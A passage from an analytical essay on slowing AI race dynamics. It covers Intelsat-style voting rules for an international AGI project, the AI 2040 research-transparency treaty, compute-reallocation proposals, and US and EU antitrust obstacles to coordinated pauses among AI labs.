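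The voting rules limited what the United States, the largest member, could do alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision required 12.5 percent of votes in addition to the American ones. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 percent, so at least some European members had to agree. But on budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could delay but not stop a launch that the other allies supported. An AI project with the same rule would give cautious members two months to make their case, which may be less time than a safety test needs.

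Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* adapts the model to AI. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would invest in return for equity and ban frontier training runs outside the project. Votes would be based on equity, with 52 percent for the United States. Most decisions would need a simple majority, but major ones would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

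The United States could therefore pass an ordinary decision alone, while a major one would need at least six of the nine founders. If releasing a model counted as an ordinary decision, the United States could set the release date by itself. How the treaty classifies a release could therefore affect the pace of deployment more than how it divides the profits.

The project would also need rules for working with companies. Intelsat hired outside firms through competitive contracts, and the AI project would contract out development too. If contractors' pay depended on when they delivered, the inner race would continue among them.

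A united project may also compete harder with outsiders than a loose coalition does. In the example with three labs and a prize of 90, A and B together spend 10 when they split the prize equally and each chooses its own effort. If one manager chooses for both and counts the whole prize, the pair spends 22.5, and so does C. The three labs' total is then 45, less than the 60 without a coalition but more than the 30 under the equal split.

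MacAskill proposes stopping rival projects altogether. He argues in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* that most of the benefit comes from a monopoly on developing AGI and from safeguards that keep the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. Countries outside the project would receive some equity if they remained in good standing, and would lose all AI-related trade if they did not. These terms give outsiders a reason to accept the monopoly, but probably not a strong enough one for China, which has its own labs. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that including China could reduce racing, but would slow negotiations and make it harder to share sensitive technology.

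A reader of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* on the Effective Altruism Forum objects that a project with many members might be unable to keep the technology from spreading. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest giving full technical access only to a few founders. That would protect secrets better, but the other members would pay for a system they could not inspect.

Intelsat's initial shares were temporary because its founders, wanting to start quickly, signed interim agreements and promised to negotiate permanent ones later. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40 percent. The United States had expected to lose influence and accepted this because the early decisions mattered most to it. A country whose lead in AI was growing might refuse to renegotiate, and MacAskill and Hadshar leave open how the other members could enforce their rights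 against a member with a decisive advantage.

### Sharing research under a treaty

Labs could also share what they discover. *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2026, recommends but does not predict a "Plan A" in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, an unofficial account of the plan, the two countries would first declare their compute and pause training. Training would resume under "Total Research Transparency", with all frontier companies publishing their algorithms and giving others access to their models, but not publishing the models' weights.

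As with immediate publication in Gan's model, no lab could get ahead by keeping a discovery to itself, and nobody would have to estimate what the discovery was worth. Labs could still compete on compute and products.

The companies with the best secrets would lose out. Plan A expects "strong opposition" from "the leading AI companies". It also proposes a "Citizen's Dividend" to help Americans cope with unemployment, but this would go to the public and do nothing to win over a leading lab. Publication also reduces the reward for all research, including safety research, which hardlyworking1 thinks the plan does too little to encourage.

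Governments would enforce the treaty by threatening to destroy computing capacity. In the scenario, China builds new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, so that each country could quickly move against the other's if the deal collapsed. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before that point; in one episode, the two presidents simply bargain and threaten each other over a new training method. One of the plan's defenders replied in the comments that even this would be better than the present situation and invited the critic to suggest a better procedure. The critic answered that governments would hesitate to sign without one. That seems right, because a penalty that would cripple both economies is hard to use against a small breach.

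### Moving compute from research to customers

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that labs shift compute from making models more capable to serving customers. In their example, capabilities research falls from 66 to 20 percent of a lab's compute, while serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. The lab would publish a breakdown of its compute use, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check it. Dean and Larsen want labs to report through channels that carry penalties for false statements, first the safety frameworks that California law requires and later financial disclosures.

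Labs share no profits under this plan, but slowing down costs each lab less because a lab that owes a fixed bill for chips can earn money from them while it waits. The gain may be smaller than any one lab would expect, since prices would probably fall if every lab more than doubled the capacity it offered to customers.

The plan could also encourage aggressive deployment while slowing research. Labs with spare capacity would compete to sign up users for their existing models, and could reduce checks on new uses to attract more users. If the existing models are well understood, this competition is less worrying than a race to build stronger systems.

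AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests legally requiring labs to devote at least 70 percent of compute to outside customers and at least 25 percent to safety research. It also suggests making the safety results public. Labs would then have little reason to disguise capabilities research as safety work, since rivals would get the findings free. The remaining 5 percent of compute could go to capabilities research, and AI Futures Project assumes that the safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent would. The total of 10 percent is close to the 8 percent that labs in Gan's model would choose if they split half the contested prize equally, so a compute limit and a sharing rule might slow research by similar amounts.

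A limit expressed as a percentage still lets a lab go faster by buying more chips. A lab that doubles its compute can double its research and still comply. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead recommends a hard cap on the total compute a company uses for research. Such a cap would remove the incentive to pool compute for research, but would hold a large lab back more than a small one.

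An American limit would not apply to foreign labs. AI Futures Project replies that these labs would also slow down somewhat, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. This would slow them only while they are behind American labs.

### Competition law

A rule that reduces labs' incentive to race also reduces their incentive to compete, which competition law tries to preserve. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In Citizen Publishing v. United States (1969), the Supreme Court ruled against two newspapers in Tucson, Arizona, that set prices together and divided their combined profits in a fixed ratio. The Court reasoned that pooling profits reduces each paper's incentive to compete for readers and advertisers. Labs that pooled profits to slow a race would be seeking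 the same effect. A Windfall Clause may be easier to defend because it sends the money to good causes rather than to rivals.

Joint slowdowns carry a different risk because they may violate antitrust law. Holland & Knight warns that courts could treat a pacing agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing protections for joint research only partly cover such an agreement. Felstead (2026) likewise concludes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause.

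Lawyers disagree about how serious the antitrust risk is. In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*, John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge argues that labs have hurt their case by asking to slow down, when they could have presented their aim as common safety procedures that would delay releases. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output in the long run and are lawful.

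European Union law prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but exempts some that bring enough benefit to consumers, go no further than necessary and leave real competition in place. It would be hard for a profit pool between leading labs to meet all these conditions. Clubic also describes how the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because, after working together on technology to reduce emissions, they agreed not to do better than the law required. Labs would face much less legal risk if they agreed on a minimum set of tests than if they agreed not to exceed it.

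Exchanging technical warnings carries less antitrust risk. In 2014, the two US competition agencies stated that companies could share properly limited information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the statement does not settle whether rivals may coordinate their development pace or release dates. Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan before they carry it out. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that they have had less general guidance since December 2024, when the agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026, the agencies asked for comments on a replacement.

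The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that in September 2026 Amodei sought more certainty by asking the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Chris Lehane of OpenAI saw no need for a waiver merely to discuss safety. By October 7, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

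Officials were unenthusiastic. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an exemption, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for safety work but offered to meet any lab with a concern. As of mid-October, the department was reportedly considering new guidance, and the companies had no exemption.

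AI labs would probably need an antitrust waiver to divide their gains. They would not need one to obey a compute limit that Congress imposed on all of them, because they would be following a law rather than an agreement. A waiver that covered only safety talks would let labs agree on tests, but a lab that finished its tests early would still keep whatever it gained by launching first.
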